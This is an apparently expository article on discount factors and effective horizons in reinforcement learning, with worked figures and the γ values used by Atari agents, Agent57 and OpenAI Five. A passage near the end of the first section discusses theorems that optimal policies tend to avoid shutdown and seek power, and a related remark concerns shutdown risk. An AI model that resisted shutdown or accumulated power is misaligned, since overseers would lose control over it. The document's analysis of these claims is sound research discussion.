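# Discount factors and effective horizons in deep reinforcement learning and language-model training

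## Rewards, episodes and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make higher rewards more likely. Engineers have used this method to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and, at scale since 2022, large language models. In each case they must decide how much later rewards should count. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number from 0 to 1 that determines this. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and at γ = 1 a reward counts the same whenever it comes.

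### Agent, environment and policy

The usual terms are those Sutton and Barto (2018) use in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook. They call the learner and decision maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. Anything the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, so a robot's motors are part of it. The computation of the reward is too, even if the agent knows exactly how it works.

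An agent interacts with its environment in steps. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment responds with a reward, which is a single number, and a new state.

One example in the chapter is a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go back and recharge. Each can is worth 1 point. Searching on a low battery sometimes drains it, and then a person has to rescue the robot, which brings a penalty of 3 points. A small table specifies the whole problem by listing the probability of each next state and the expected reward for each state and action.

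A table of this kind is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and the probabilities of the next state and reward given the present state and action. Many authors also include γ. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state rather than an assumption about the world: the state must include everything about the past that still makes a difference. Real agents often observe less than the full state. For example, a camera in a maze shows only what is in front of it. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, treats the fully observed MDP as a special case of a more general, partially observed one.

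Text generation fits this scheme well. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far, the action as the next token (a word or part of one), and the environment as a step that only appends that token. All the randomness therefore comes from the model's choices.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. In the systems covered here, the policy is a neural network, and training changes the policy by changing the network's weights.

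### Episodes, returns and optimal policies

Many tasks consist of separate attempts, called episodes, such as a game of chess, a run through a maze, or an answer to a question. An episode ends in a terminal state. The environment then resets, and the next episode starts regardless of how the last one ended. Rewards add up only within an episode. Tasks with no natural end, such as running a chemical plant, are called continuing tasks.

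What the agent's training aims to maximize is the return, the discounted sum of rewards from the present step onward:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + γ³ rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for the action at step t. A reward k steps later has weight γᵏ, and the sum runs to the end of the episode. Everything after the first term is γ times the return from the next step, so Gₜ = rₜ + γ Gₜ₊₁. Most learning algorithms use this identity to improve the estimate for one state without needing anything beyond the next state.

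The return depends on chance as well as on the policy, so the theory uses its average. The value function of a policy gives, for each state, the expected return from starting there and following the policy. An optimal policy has a value in every state at least as high as that of any other policy. Every finite MDP with γ below 1 has at least one optimal policy.

The optimal policy can depend on γ even when the environment and rewards stay the same. An exercise in Sutton and Barto's chapter shows this with a single repeated decision. Going left gives a reward of 1 immediately and 0 on the way back to the start, while going right gives 0 immediately and 2 on the way back. The return is 1/(1 − γ²) for always going left and 2γ/(1 − γ²) for always going right, so going right is better exactly when γ exceeds 0.5.

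An agent with γ near 1 is farsighted, in the textbook's term, and one with γ = 0 is myopic. Farsighted describes how heavily the agent weights future rewards and doesn't imply that it plans. If the agent already has the optimal values of the states, it can act optimally by comparing the immediate consequences of its available actions, because those values already account for future rewards. A network that makes one quick calculation per move can therefore be farsighted, and a program that searches fifty moves ahead may not be.

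Training rarely reaches an optimal policy in practice. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ states, and Sutton and Barto estimate that solving it exactly would take thousands of years on the fastest computers of their day. Training instead produces approximations, which are often very good in frequent situations but may be poor elsewhere. Applying a theorem about optimal policies to a trained system therefore requires showing that the result still holds for the approximation.

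### Why discount at all

The textbook reason for discounting is that it keeps the total reward finite in continuing tasks. If one policy earns 1 point per step and another earns 2, both totals are infinite without discounting, so they don't show which policy is better. With γ = 0.99, the totals are 100 and 200. In general, a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon. This reason doesn't apply when every episode is guaranteed to end within a limited number of steps, so γ = 1 is legitimate there. Murphy also mentions an alternative for continuing tasks, which is to maximize the average reward per step instead of the sum.

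Discounting also expresses a preference for reaching goals sooner. Suppose a robot receives 1 point for escaping from a maze and nothing otherwise. Without discounting, the return is 1 whether it escapes after ten steps or ten thousand, so the objective doesn't favour the shorter route. Murphy gives figures for γ = 0.99, where a goal worth 1 point is worth 0.86 from 15 steps away and 0.84 from 17. The designer could get a similar effect without discounting by subtracting a point for every step spent in the maze.

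*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts the discount factor in economics, which describes how a person trades present against future consumption, with the one in reinforcement learning, which users often just tune. The economist Tjalling Koopmans derived a constant discount factor γ in 1960 from two assumptions: people prefer earlier rewards to equal later ones, and only relative delays matter, not calendar dates. Under a constant factor, delaying two options equally never reverses the choice between them. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) collects evidence that humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons fit a different curve better, with weights of the form 1/(1 + kt) for a delay t. When k = 1, a reward of 1 now is worth more than a reward of 1.5 one step later, but delaying both by ten steps reverses the preference.

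The same weights can also be read as the probabilities that the interaction is still running. Suppose the agent values later rewards as much as immediate ones, but the interaction ends after each step with probability 1 − γ. A reward k steps away then arrives with probability γ to the power k, so the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) gives this identity and its limitation, which is that the chance of ending must be the same in every state and after every action. An agent whose behaviour affects whether someone switches it off violates that condition. The risk of shutdown then belongs in the transition probabilities of the MDP, and no single γ can represent it.

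The remaining reason for discounting, and an important one in practice, is that it makes learning easier. Value estimates improve through repeated updates, each of which replaces the estimate for a state with the reward plus γ times the estimate for the next state. If two sets of estimates disagree by at most 1 point, then after one full round of updates they disagree by at most γ points. Shrinking an initial error to a tenth takes about 22 rounds at γ = 0.9, about 230 at 0.99 and about 2,300 at 0.999. At γ = 1 this guarantee no longer holds. Discounting also reduces noise from distant rewards. A reward 1,000 steps away depends on everything that happens in between, and *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) lists lower variance and smaller approximation errors from distant rewards among the benefits of discounting. At γ = 0.99 such a reward has a weight of about 0.00004, which removes nearly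 all of its noise but also nearly all of its information.

An engineer who lowers γ to stabilize training may have no view about whether earlier rewards should count for more, but the lower γ still changes which policy is optimal. The value of γ alone is therefore not reliable evidence of what the designers wanted.

### One point now or ten points later

Suppose an agent can take 1 point now or receive 10 points in 100 steps instead, and the episode has no other rewards. Taking the point has a return of 1, while waiting has a return of 10 × γ¹⁰⁰. Waiting is better only if γ¹⁰⁰ exceeds 0.1, which requires γ to be above about 0.977.

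| γ | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Present worth of the 10 points | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 0.0003 | take 1 now |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.06 | take 1 now |
| 0.97 | 0.048 | 0.48 | take 1 now |
| 0.98 | 0.133 | 1.33 | wait |
| 0.99 | 0.366 | 3.66 | wait |
| 0.999 | 0.905 | 9.05 | wait |
| 1 | 1 | 10 | wait |

A small difference in γ can reverse the optimal choice. An agent choosing between 1 point now and 10 points in 100 steps should take the 1 point if γ is 0.97, but wait if γ is 0.98. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the delayed reward worth about two and a half times as much. The threshold for waiting also depends on the delay. If the 10 points arrive in 10 steps, waiting is better for any γ above 0.794; if they arrive in 1,000 steps, γ must exceed 0.9977. Whether a γ of 0.99 is effectively "close to 1" therefore depends on how many steps away the important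 rewards are.

### What counts as a step

A discount factor is hard to interpret without knowing what a step is. Discounting applies per decision rather than per second, and Sutton and Barto note that steps need not correspond to fixed intervals of real time. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating γ as part of the objective and separate from the interval at which a robot samples its sensors.

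An agent's effective horizon in seconds depends on both γ and the length of each step. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, distinguish algorithmic time, which counts steps, from physical time, which is the number of steps multiplied by the length of each. A controller that acts 10 times a second with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, or 10 seconds. If a hardware upgrade lets it act 50 times a second and γ stays the same, those 100 steps last only 2 seconds, and the agent unintentionally becomes more short-sighted. To keep the horizon at 10 seconds, γ has to rise to about 0.998.

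A discount per second can also be converted to a discount per step. *An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) uses a discount of 0.5 per second, which looks very low next to the values common in the field but equals about 0.98 per step for a robot that samples every 30 milliseconds.

In software, the length of a step varies widely, so the same discount factor can cover very different amounts of time. At γ = 0.99, a reward loses nine tenths of its weight after about 229 steps, so 10 points later are worth more than 1 point now only if they arrive within that many steps. If a step is one frame of a 60-frame-per-second video game, 229 steps last just under 4 seconds. If a step is a token, they cover about a paragraph of text. If a step is a tool call by a language-model agent, such as running a test suite, and each call takes a minute, they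 last almost 4 hours.

One unit of time can also contain many smaller ones. If an agent writes 500 tokens before each tool call and γ = 0.99 per token, the discount from one call to the next is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 0.007, so rewards from later calls get almost no weight. Applying 0.99 once per call instead would be equivalent to about 0.99998 per token. A single step can also cover the whole episode. Lambert notes in *Lecture 3* of his course on training language models from human feedback that many implementations treat an entire response as one action. The reward is then zero steps away and has weight γ⁰ = 1, so the value of γ makes no difference.

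These details also matter to an argument about AI safety. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and, at γ = 1, to avoid being shut down. They conjecture that optimal policies also tend to accumulate resources when γ is close to 1. The reach of such theorems is disputed, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that they fall well short of showing that AI systems would seek power on a catastrophic scale. Part of this dispute can be checked, because whether the theorems describe actual systems depends on the value of γ, the kind of step and the episode length that engineers choose, and on what those choices mean.

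## What the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) measures

The effective horizon is easier to interpret than γ because it is a number of steps, which an engineer can compare with the delays in a task. Discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but their effective horizons are 100 and 1,000 steps. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still count, although it is easy to misread the horizon as a cutoff.

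### Two derivations

One derivation adds up the discount weights. Let S be their sum:

S = 1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + …

Let S be the sum of the discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² + …. The terms after the 1 add up to γS, so S = 1 + γS, which gives S = 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the weights add up to 100. An agent that receives the same reward at every step forever therefore has a discounted return equal to the undiscounted total of that reward over 100 steps.

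The other derivation uses the process that stops after each step with probability 1 − γ, where the discount weights are the probabilities of reaching each step. The average number of steps is the sum of these probabilities, which is again 1/(1 − γ). A process with a 1% chance of stopping after each step lasts 100 steps on average. Some papers give a number one lower. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) starts counting at zero, so it gives a mean lifetime of 19 periods for a discount factor of 0.95, where 1/(1 − γ) is 20.

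Individual lifetimes vary widely around this average. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* gives their variance as γ/(1 − γ)². At γ = 0.99, the standard deviation is therefore 99.5 steps, almost as large as the mean. Half of all runs end within 69 steps, and about 1 in 150 lasts longer than 500.

*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) applies the same reasoning to an industrial process. A controller acts once an hour, and the process has a 70% chance of lasting 20 years, or 175,200 steps. Solving γ¹⁷⁵²⁰⁰ = 0.7 gives γ ≈ 0.999998. The effective horizon is about 491,000 hours, or 56 years. It is much longer than 20 years because a constant risk of stopping lets some processes run for a century or more. Real equipment wears out, and the paper describes discounting as only a coarse model of a finite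 lifetime.

### A scale rather than a cutoff

The first m steps hold 1 − γᵐ of the total weight. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) uses this formula for past outcomes that gradually lose influence, and it applies equally to future rewards. When m equals the effective horizon, γᵐ is (1 − 1/m)ᵐ, which is close to 1/e, or 0.37, for any γ near 1. About 63% of the weight therefore lies within one effective horizon, about 86% within two, and about 95% within three.

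The half-life is the delay at which a reward loses half its weight. Solving γʰ = 1/2 gives h = ln 2/(−ln γ), which is about 0.69 times the effective horizon when γ is near 1. The first h steps also hold half of the total weight.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Delay at which a reward's weight is 1% (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 458 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 231 | 1,533 |
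| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 | 6,931 | 46,049 |

Authors define "effective horizon" differently, and not all of them use it for 1/(1 − γ). Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, uses the term for the half-life, which is 69 steps when γ = 0.99, and calls 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps, the quasi-horizon. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines the effective horizon as the number of steps that hold all but a chosen small fraction ε of the weight. For the same γ, that is 299 steps if ε is 5% and 459 if it is 1%.

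### Rewards beyond the horizon

A large enough reward can determine an agent's choice even if it is far beyond the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away has a weight of 0.0066, so an agent that could take 1 point now should wait only if the later reward is more than about 152 points. At 1,000 steps, the threshold is about 23,000 points.

Many modest rewards beyond the effective horizon can together outweigh earlier ones. Suppose one option gives a reward of 1 per step for 100 steps and then nothing, while another gives nothing for 100 steps and then 2 per step forever. At γ = 0.99, the first has a discounted return of 63.4 and the second 73.2. The agent should choose the second, even though all its rewards come after the effective horizon of 100 steps.

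An engineer who wants to ignore all rewards after some step needs to know how large those rewards can be. If no reward exceeds r, the rewards from τ steps ahead onward add at most γ^τ × r/(1 − γ) to the discounted return. At γ = 0.99, this bound falls below 0.01 at 917 steps if r is 1, and at 1,604 steps if r is 1,000.

A real cutoff would produce quite different behaviour. In an example from Hutter, an agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward is (k − 1)/k at step k, so waiting always raises it slightly. An agent that counts rewards at the current step and the next one in full, and ignores all others, always prefers to collect one step later, so it waits forever and gets nothing. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) describes the same failure and notes that agents with a fixed cutoff are nevertheless widely used. An agent that discounts with γ = 0.99 avoids this problem. Steps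 10 and 11 tie as the best times to collect, and the plan made at the start remains optimal as time passes.

### Episode length and the case γ = 1

The effective horizon does not depend on the length of an episode. In an episode of T steps, the discount weights from the first step add up to (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is 39.5 for a 50-step episode and almost exactly 100 for a 10,000-step one. In the short episode, even a reward at the last step has a weight of 0.61 at the start, so the end of the episode limits the return more than discounting does, while in the long episode discounting limits it more. But the weights start again from 1 at every step, so the horizon moves with the agent. A reward at step 5,050 has almost no weight at step 1 but a weight of 0.61 at step 5,000.

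The discount weights can be interpreted as random stopping, but the environment doesn't normally stop at random with probability 1 − γ at each step. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* points out that researchers typically fix the maximum episode length and then report the undiscounted total reward. This differs from the discounted reward that they train the agent to maximize.

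At γ = 1, the formula 1/(1 − γ) divides by zero, and the discount weights of a process that never ends have the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit. In an episode of T steps, the weights sum to (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), which approaches T as γ approaches 1. Theorists often model the end of an episode as a final state that repeats forever with a reward of 0, so at γ = 1 the weights after the end are still 1 but add nothing to the return.

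An infinite effective horizon means only that rewards within the episode aren't discounted. It doesn't lengthen the episode or add the next episode's rewards to the return. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model's answer as such an episode. Each token is a step, the number of tokens is limited, and the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer. At γ = 1, the expected return is the probability of a correct answer.

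### The number of steps an agent computes ahead

The effective horizon also differs from lookahead, the number of future steps an agent works through before it acts. A farsighted agent has a long effective horizon but need not plan at all. Turner and colleagues use "farsighted" in this sense in their work on power-seeking, where they take the optimal policy for each γ as given, regardless of how much computation finding it would require.

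An experiment in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) varied γ for a planning agent while keeping its maximum search depth at 10 steps. The agent could take a small reward at every step or work towards much larger, delayed ones. With γ at 0.4 or below, it always took the small rewards, which earns 792 points in total. With γ at 0.6 or above, it pursued the large ones and earned 33,000. At 0.5 it switched between the two. The effective horizon rises only from 1.7 to 2.5 steps between γ = 0.4 and γ = 0.6. Search depth also limited the agent, because at some points 10 steps were too few to plan for two large rewards in a row, however high γ was.

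GAE λ also doesn't affect 1/(1 − γ). It is a training parameter that sets how far ahead an algorithm relies on observed rewards before using a value estimate.

### A measure of difficulty with the same name

*Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) uses "effective horizon" for a measure of how hard it is to find an optimal policy in a given environment. The definition is based on a simple learning algorithm. At each step of the episode, the algorithm tries every sequence of k actions m times, taking random actions afterwards until the episode ends, and averages the total rewards for each sequence. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average and moves on to the next step.

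With A possible actions and T steps per episode, this takes T² × Aᵏ × m steps of experience, which equals T² × Aᴴ when H = k + log_A m. Their effective horizon is the smallest H, over all choices of k and m, that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. For example, if there are 3 actions and trying each one with 81 random runs is enough, then k is 1 and m is 81, or 3⁴, so H is 1 + 4 = 5.

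H can be small even when rewards come late. Suppose each correct action earns 1 point. H is small because random runs quickly reveal which actions are better. If the environment holds back all the points until the end of the episode, H stays small, because the random runs continue to the end and still collect them. Discounting with a low γ, by contrast, would make the delayed points nearly worthless at the start of the episode. H is large when only one exact sequence of actions earns anything, since random runs almost never find it.

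Laidlaw and colleagues calculated H for 155 environments without randomness, most of them shortened Atari games and levels of other video games. They used γ = 1 throughout, so 1/(1 − γ) was infinite, while H was usually far smaller than the episode length. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2. This gives an upper estimate of about 180 million steps of experience, compared with about 10²⁵ in the worst case for an episode of that length. The estimate is loose, since two standard training algorithms, PPO and DQN, needed fewer than 1.5 million steps.

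H was better than the other bounds tested at ranking environments by how much experience PPO needed. Its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the actual amount, against 0.69 for the next-best bound. However, calculating H requires a complete table of the environment, which is not available for most tasks of practical interest.

### Shorter planning horizons for inaccurate models

An agent may also plan over a shorter horizon than its task has. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, distinguish two discount factors. The evaluation discount factor is part of the task and is used to measure how good a policy is. A planning algorithm uses the guidance discount factor to choose a policy. If the algorithm has a perfect model of the environment, the only possible benefit of lowering the guidance factor is less computation.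 If it has to estimate the model from limited data, a lower guidance factor can produce a better policy.

They attribute this to overfitting. At γ = 0, the optimal policy takes the highest immediate reward in each state, whatever the model predicts about later states. As γ rises, more policies are optimal under at least one possible set of transition probabilities, until nearly every policy is. With more candidates, a policy is more likely to look best only because of noise in the data.

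"The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy" (Jiang et al., 2015) bounds the loss from planning in a learned model with a guidance discount factor γ lower than the evaluation discount factor. The bound has two parts. The first, due to the shorter horizon, is the difference between the two effective horizons multiplied by the largest reward. Lowering the factor from 0.99 to 0.9 shortens the effective horizon from 100 steps to 10, which can reduce the return by up to 90 times the largest reward. The second part, due to errors in the model, grows with γ and shrinks as data accumulates. The best guidance factor is usually above zero but below the evaluation factor.

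Jiang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 random environments with 10 states and 2 actions each, using an evaluation factor of 0.99. The planner estimated each environment using 5 to 50 runs of 10 steps. On average, the best guidance factor was well below 0.99 at every amount of data, and it rose as the data increased. The pattern was similar when they varied the depth of the search algorithm UCT. An intermediate depth gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased with the number of simulated runs, although episodes usually lasted hundreds of steps. They also mention that programs like UCT usually set their search depth to 1/(1 − γ), which makes two separate quantities easy to confuse.

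### When γ is close to 1

Whether γ counts as close to 1 depends on the delay, as the earlier choice between 1 point now and 10 points later showed, and also on the size of the rewards. With a delay of 10 steps, waiting for 10 points is better when γ exceeds 0.794. This threshold rises to 0.933 if the later reward is 2 points, and to 0.999 if it is 1.01 points. In the 2-point case, waiting is better exactly when the delay is shorter than the half-life.

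Above the threshold, waiting remains the better choice however close γ comes to 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) call this threshold the Blackwell discount factor in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. In general, it is the value of γ above which the set of optimal policies no longer changes. They prove that every finite MDP has one below 1. The difference in value between two policies is a ratio of two polynomials in γ, so it is either always zero or zero at only finitely many values of γ. A finite MDP also has only finitely many policies that pick one fixed action in each state, so their ranking stops changing above some γ below 1. Policies that are optimal above the Blackwell discount factor are also average-reward optimal.

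The optimal policy can change more than once as γ increases. In one example from Grand-Clément and Petrik, an action that earns 1 point immediately is optimal for γ below 1/4. Between 1/4 and 1/2, a second action is better, which earns 6 points one step later and loses 8 the step after that. Above 1/2 the first action is optimal again, but a third action ties with it at exactly 3/4, which makes 3/4 the Blackwell discount factor. Grand-Clément and Petrik also show that the optimal policy can switch any number of times even in an environment with only two policies. Finding the same optimal policy at 0.9 and 0.99 therefore doesn't prove that either value is above the Blackwell discount factor.

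The general formula for a safe value of γ is little help in practice. For an environment with three states, no randomness, and rewards of −1, 0 or 1, it gives a value about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ below 1, which rounds to exactly 1 in double-precision arithmetic. The true threshold is often much lower. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* found a threshold of about 0.83 in a small navigation task, an effective horizon of only 6 steps. It also shows that the threshold changes with the number of states and the size of the rewards, even among environments of the same type.

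The threshold can also depend on how an agent trades speed against reliability. In an example from Ayoub and colleagues, one policy reaches its goal quickly but sometimes fails, while another always succeeds but takes longer. If the quick policy takes 2 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, and the reliable one takes 3 or 4 steps with equal probability, the reliable policy is better only when γ exceeds 0.932. The threshold is far higher when answers are long and differ little in accuracy. If a 1,000-token answer is correct 82% of the time and a 500-token answer 80% of the time, the longer answer is better only when γ per token exceeds 0.99995.

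The γ an agent needs can differ even among small planning problems. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared a planner that also values gathering information with one that counts only rewards. On a problem with a single kind of observation, both planners succeeded at least 99% of the time at every γ from 0.9 to 1. On two problems that require several observations, both planners were effectively short-sighted at 0.9 and 0.95. At 0.99, the information-gathering planner's success rate was higher than the reward-only planner's by 7 percentage points on one problem and 22 on the other, about the same gaps as without discounting.

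## Discount factors used in game-playing and control agents

Atari 2600 games were the first common test for deep reinforcement learning. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained neural networks to play seven of them. Their program, DQN, estimates the discounted return of each available action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. The paper defines the discount factor γ but doesn't give its value. *Rainbow* (2017), which combines several later improvements to DQN, lists γ = 0.99 among the settings it took from earlier agents, and many Atari agents still use that value.

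### Atari steps in seconds

Atari games run at 60 frames per second. DQN chooses an action on every fourth frame and repeats it on the frames in between, so it makes 15 decisions a second. At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon of 100 steps therefore lasts about 7 seconds of play. At γ = 0.997 it lasts about 22 seconds, and at 0.9999 about 11 minutes. For Space Invaders, Mnih and colleagues used every third frame instead, because the game's lasers blink and were invisible to an agent that saw only every fourth. This gives 20 decisions a second and shortens the horizon at 0.99 to 5 seconds.

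Experimenters usually stop a game after 108,000 frames, which is 30 minutes or 27,000 decisions. At the start of a game that long, a point scored on the last decision has a weight of 0.067 if γ is 0.9999 and less than 10⁻³⁵ if γ is 0.997.

The return can also end before the game does. In *Rainbow*, as in DQN, the training algorithm treats the loss of a life as the end of the episode and sets the discount factor to 0 at that point. Points scored with the remaining lives therefore don't count towards the return of actions taken before the loss. Some later agents, such as Agent57, continue the return across lives.

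### Departures from 0.99

Some researchers chose other values. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) used 0.95, an effective horizon of only 20 steps. R2D2's use of a higher value, 0.997, was more influential. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2019) introduced R2D2, an agent with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. The agent quadrupled the previous best result on the standard set of 57 Atari games.

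That figure comes from *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), which used the same value for its agent, MuZero. MuZero learns a model of the game and searches through continuations before each move. In training, the model predicts only 5 decisions ahead, or a third of a second. Learned value estimates, rather than the search, account for the rest of the agent's 22-second horizon. MuZero still played Atari well when Schrittwieser and colleagues cut the search to a single simulation per move.

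*Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) also raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.997, since even an agent that played optimally under a lower discount factor would not get the highest possible score. This matters mainly for strong agents, because weak ones lose far more points through bad play than through a slightly wrong objective.

The best discount factor can differ from game to game. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) used 0.997 for Private Eye, where hundreds of actions may pass before the first positive reward, and 0.99 for all other games. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* trained one agent to learn value functions for ten discount factors at once.

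### Agent57 and the choice among 32 policies

A short horizon can badly distort a task, as in the game Skiing. The player races downhill through a series of gates, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the time. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) describes the reward as a penalty proportional to the total time, given only at the end.

Discounting shrinks later penalties, so it can favor slower runs. Suppose an agent receives a penalty at the end of each run, equal to 1 point per second taken. A one-minute run takes 900 decisions, so at γ = 0.997 its 60-point penalty is worth −4.0 at the start. A two-minute run takes 1,800 decisions, and its 120-point penalty is worth −0.5. The slower run is therefore better under the discounted objective, although its undiscounted penalty is twice as large. At γ = 0.9999 the values are −55 and −100, so the faster run is better.

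MuZero, with γ = 0.997, scored −29,968 on Skiing, far below the −17,098 of random play. Discounting may explain part of this result but can't explain all of it, since a version of R2D2 with the same γ scored −10,784. When Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues fixed R2D2's γ at 0.9999, it averaged −4,596. They say this beats the human baseline, but the human score in their table is slightly better, at −4,337.

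However, Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues report that the same high value made training very unstable across the full set of games. On Solaris, the agent with γ fixed at 0.9999 scored 14,815 points, while a version with 0.997 and a longer training window scored 52,501. The longer window probably accounts for some of that difference, because lengthening it also improved Solaris scores in separate tests.

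Agent57 learns 32 policies, each with its own γ between 0.99 and 0.9999 and its own weight for a novelty reward, a bonus that the training program adds when the agent reaches unfamiliar situations. The policy with no novelty reward has the highest γ, and the most exploratory policy has the lowest. They are paired this way because novelty rewards arrive almost constantly, so a short horizon captures them, whereas points in the game can be rare and late.

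All 32 policies share two networks with the same design, one that estimates future points and one that estimates future novelty rewards. Both take the current policy's number as an extra input and estimate each action's return under that policy's γ. The agent multiplies the novelty estimate by the policy's novelty weight, adds it to the points estimate, and normally takes the action with the highest total.

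A bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, picks the policy for each episode. Half the time it picks at random. Otherwise it picks the policy with the highest value of average score plus 1/√N, where N is the number of times it has picked that policy and both terms are calculated over the last 160 episodes. The 1/√N term favours policies with few recent trials, whose averages are less reliable. Training uses 256 copies of the game in parallel, each with its own bandit, because the copies also differ in how often they make random moves.

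Each of the 32 policies learns to maximize a discounted return, but the bandit compares them by the undiscounted total of game points in an episode (γ = 1). This makes γ somewhat like an ordinary tuning parameter that the program adjusts itself for each game.

The bandit's choices varied widely between games. On Skiing, it soon settled on a high γ. On Hero, it generally chose a low γ and a high novelty weight throughout. On four other games, including Gravitar and Beam Rider, it began with exploratory, short-horizon policies and moved to longer horizons as the agent improved.

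Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also tested the choice of γ without the novelty rewards, by giving R2D2 several discount factors and a bandit to choose among them. This raised the number of games on which R2D2 beat the human benchmark from 52 to 54, and its median score from about 15 to about 24 times the human level, with random play counted as zero. The full Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the benchmark on all 57 games. The last was Skiing, which took 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of play. The researchers attribute this delay to the high discount factor the game needs, which makes returns noisier.

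### Simulated bodies

Control researchers often use MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which an agent moves the joints of a simulated body, for example to make it run. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) gives 0.99 as the most common discount factor for these tasks. This corresponds to an effective horizon of 100 steps, but researchers measure performance by the undiscounted reward over 1,000 steps.

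A γ of 0.999 would match the horizon to the length of the episode, but Tang and colleagues say this rarely works well in practice. They mention noisier estimates as one possible cause. Another is that the values of different actions become almost equal, so small errors can hide which action is best.

Agents trained at γ = 0.99 can still do well over 1,000 steps, partly because most implementations leave out part of the exact formula for improving a policy's discounted return. The full formula multiplies the contribution of an action at step t by γᵗ. At γ = 0.99, an action at step 500 would then influence training less than 1% as much as the first action, and the agent would learn almost nothing about the second half of the episode. Without this factor, actions at all steps count equally, and γ discounts only the rewards that follow each action, so the agent learns at every point in the episode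 to do well over roughly the next hundred steps. That is often enough for running, since a body that keeps its balance and speed for a hundred steps is usually in a good position for the next hundred. It is a poor fit for tasks in which an early sacrifice leads to reward only near the end.

### Why OpenAI Five raised its discount factor

Dota 2 is a video game with many such sacrifices. Two teams of five players each defend a base, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. OpenAI Five, which controlled all five players on a team, beat the world champions in April 2019. The game runs at 30 frames per second and the system acted on every fourth frame, so one step lasted 0.133 seconds and a game took about 20,000 steps.

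OpenAI (2018) described an early version of OpenAI Five in a blog post. In the latest training run at that time, the company had gradually raised γ from 0.998 to 0.9997, which lengthened the half-life of a reward from 46 seconds to 5 minutes. At 0.9997, the effective horizon was 3,333 steps, or 7.4 minutes. For comparison, the post gives a half-life of 4.4 seconds for Rainbow.

In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) report raising the effective horizon of their Dota 2 agent from 60 to 840 seconds of game time over ten months of training. This corresponds to an increase in γ from about 0.9978 to 0.99984. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the exact final value of γ, 1 − 1/6300.

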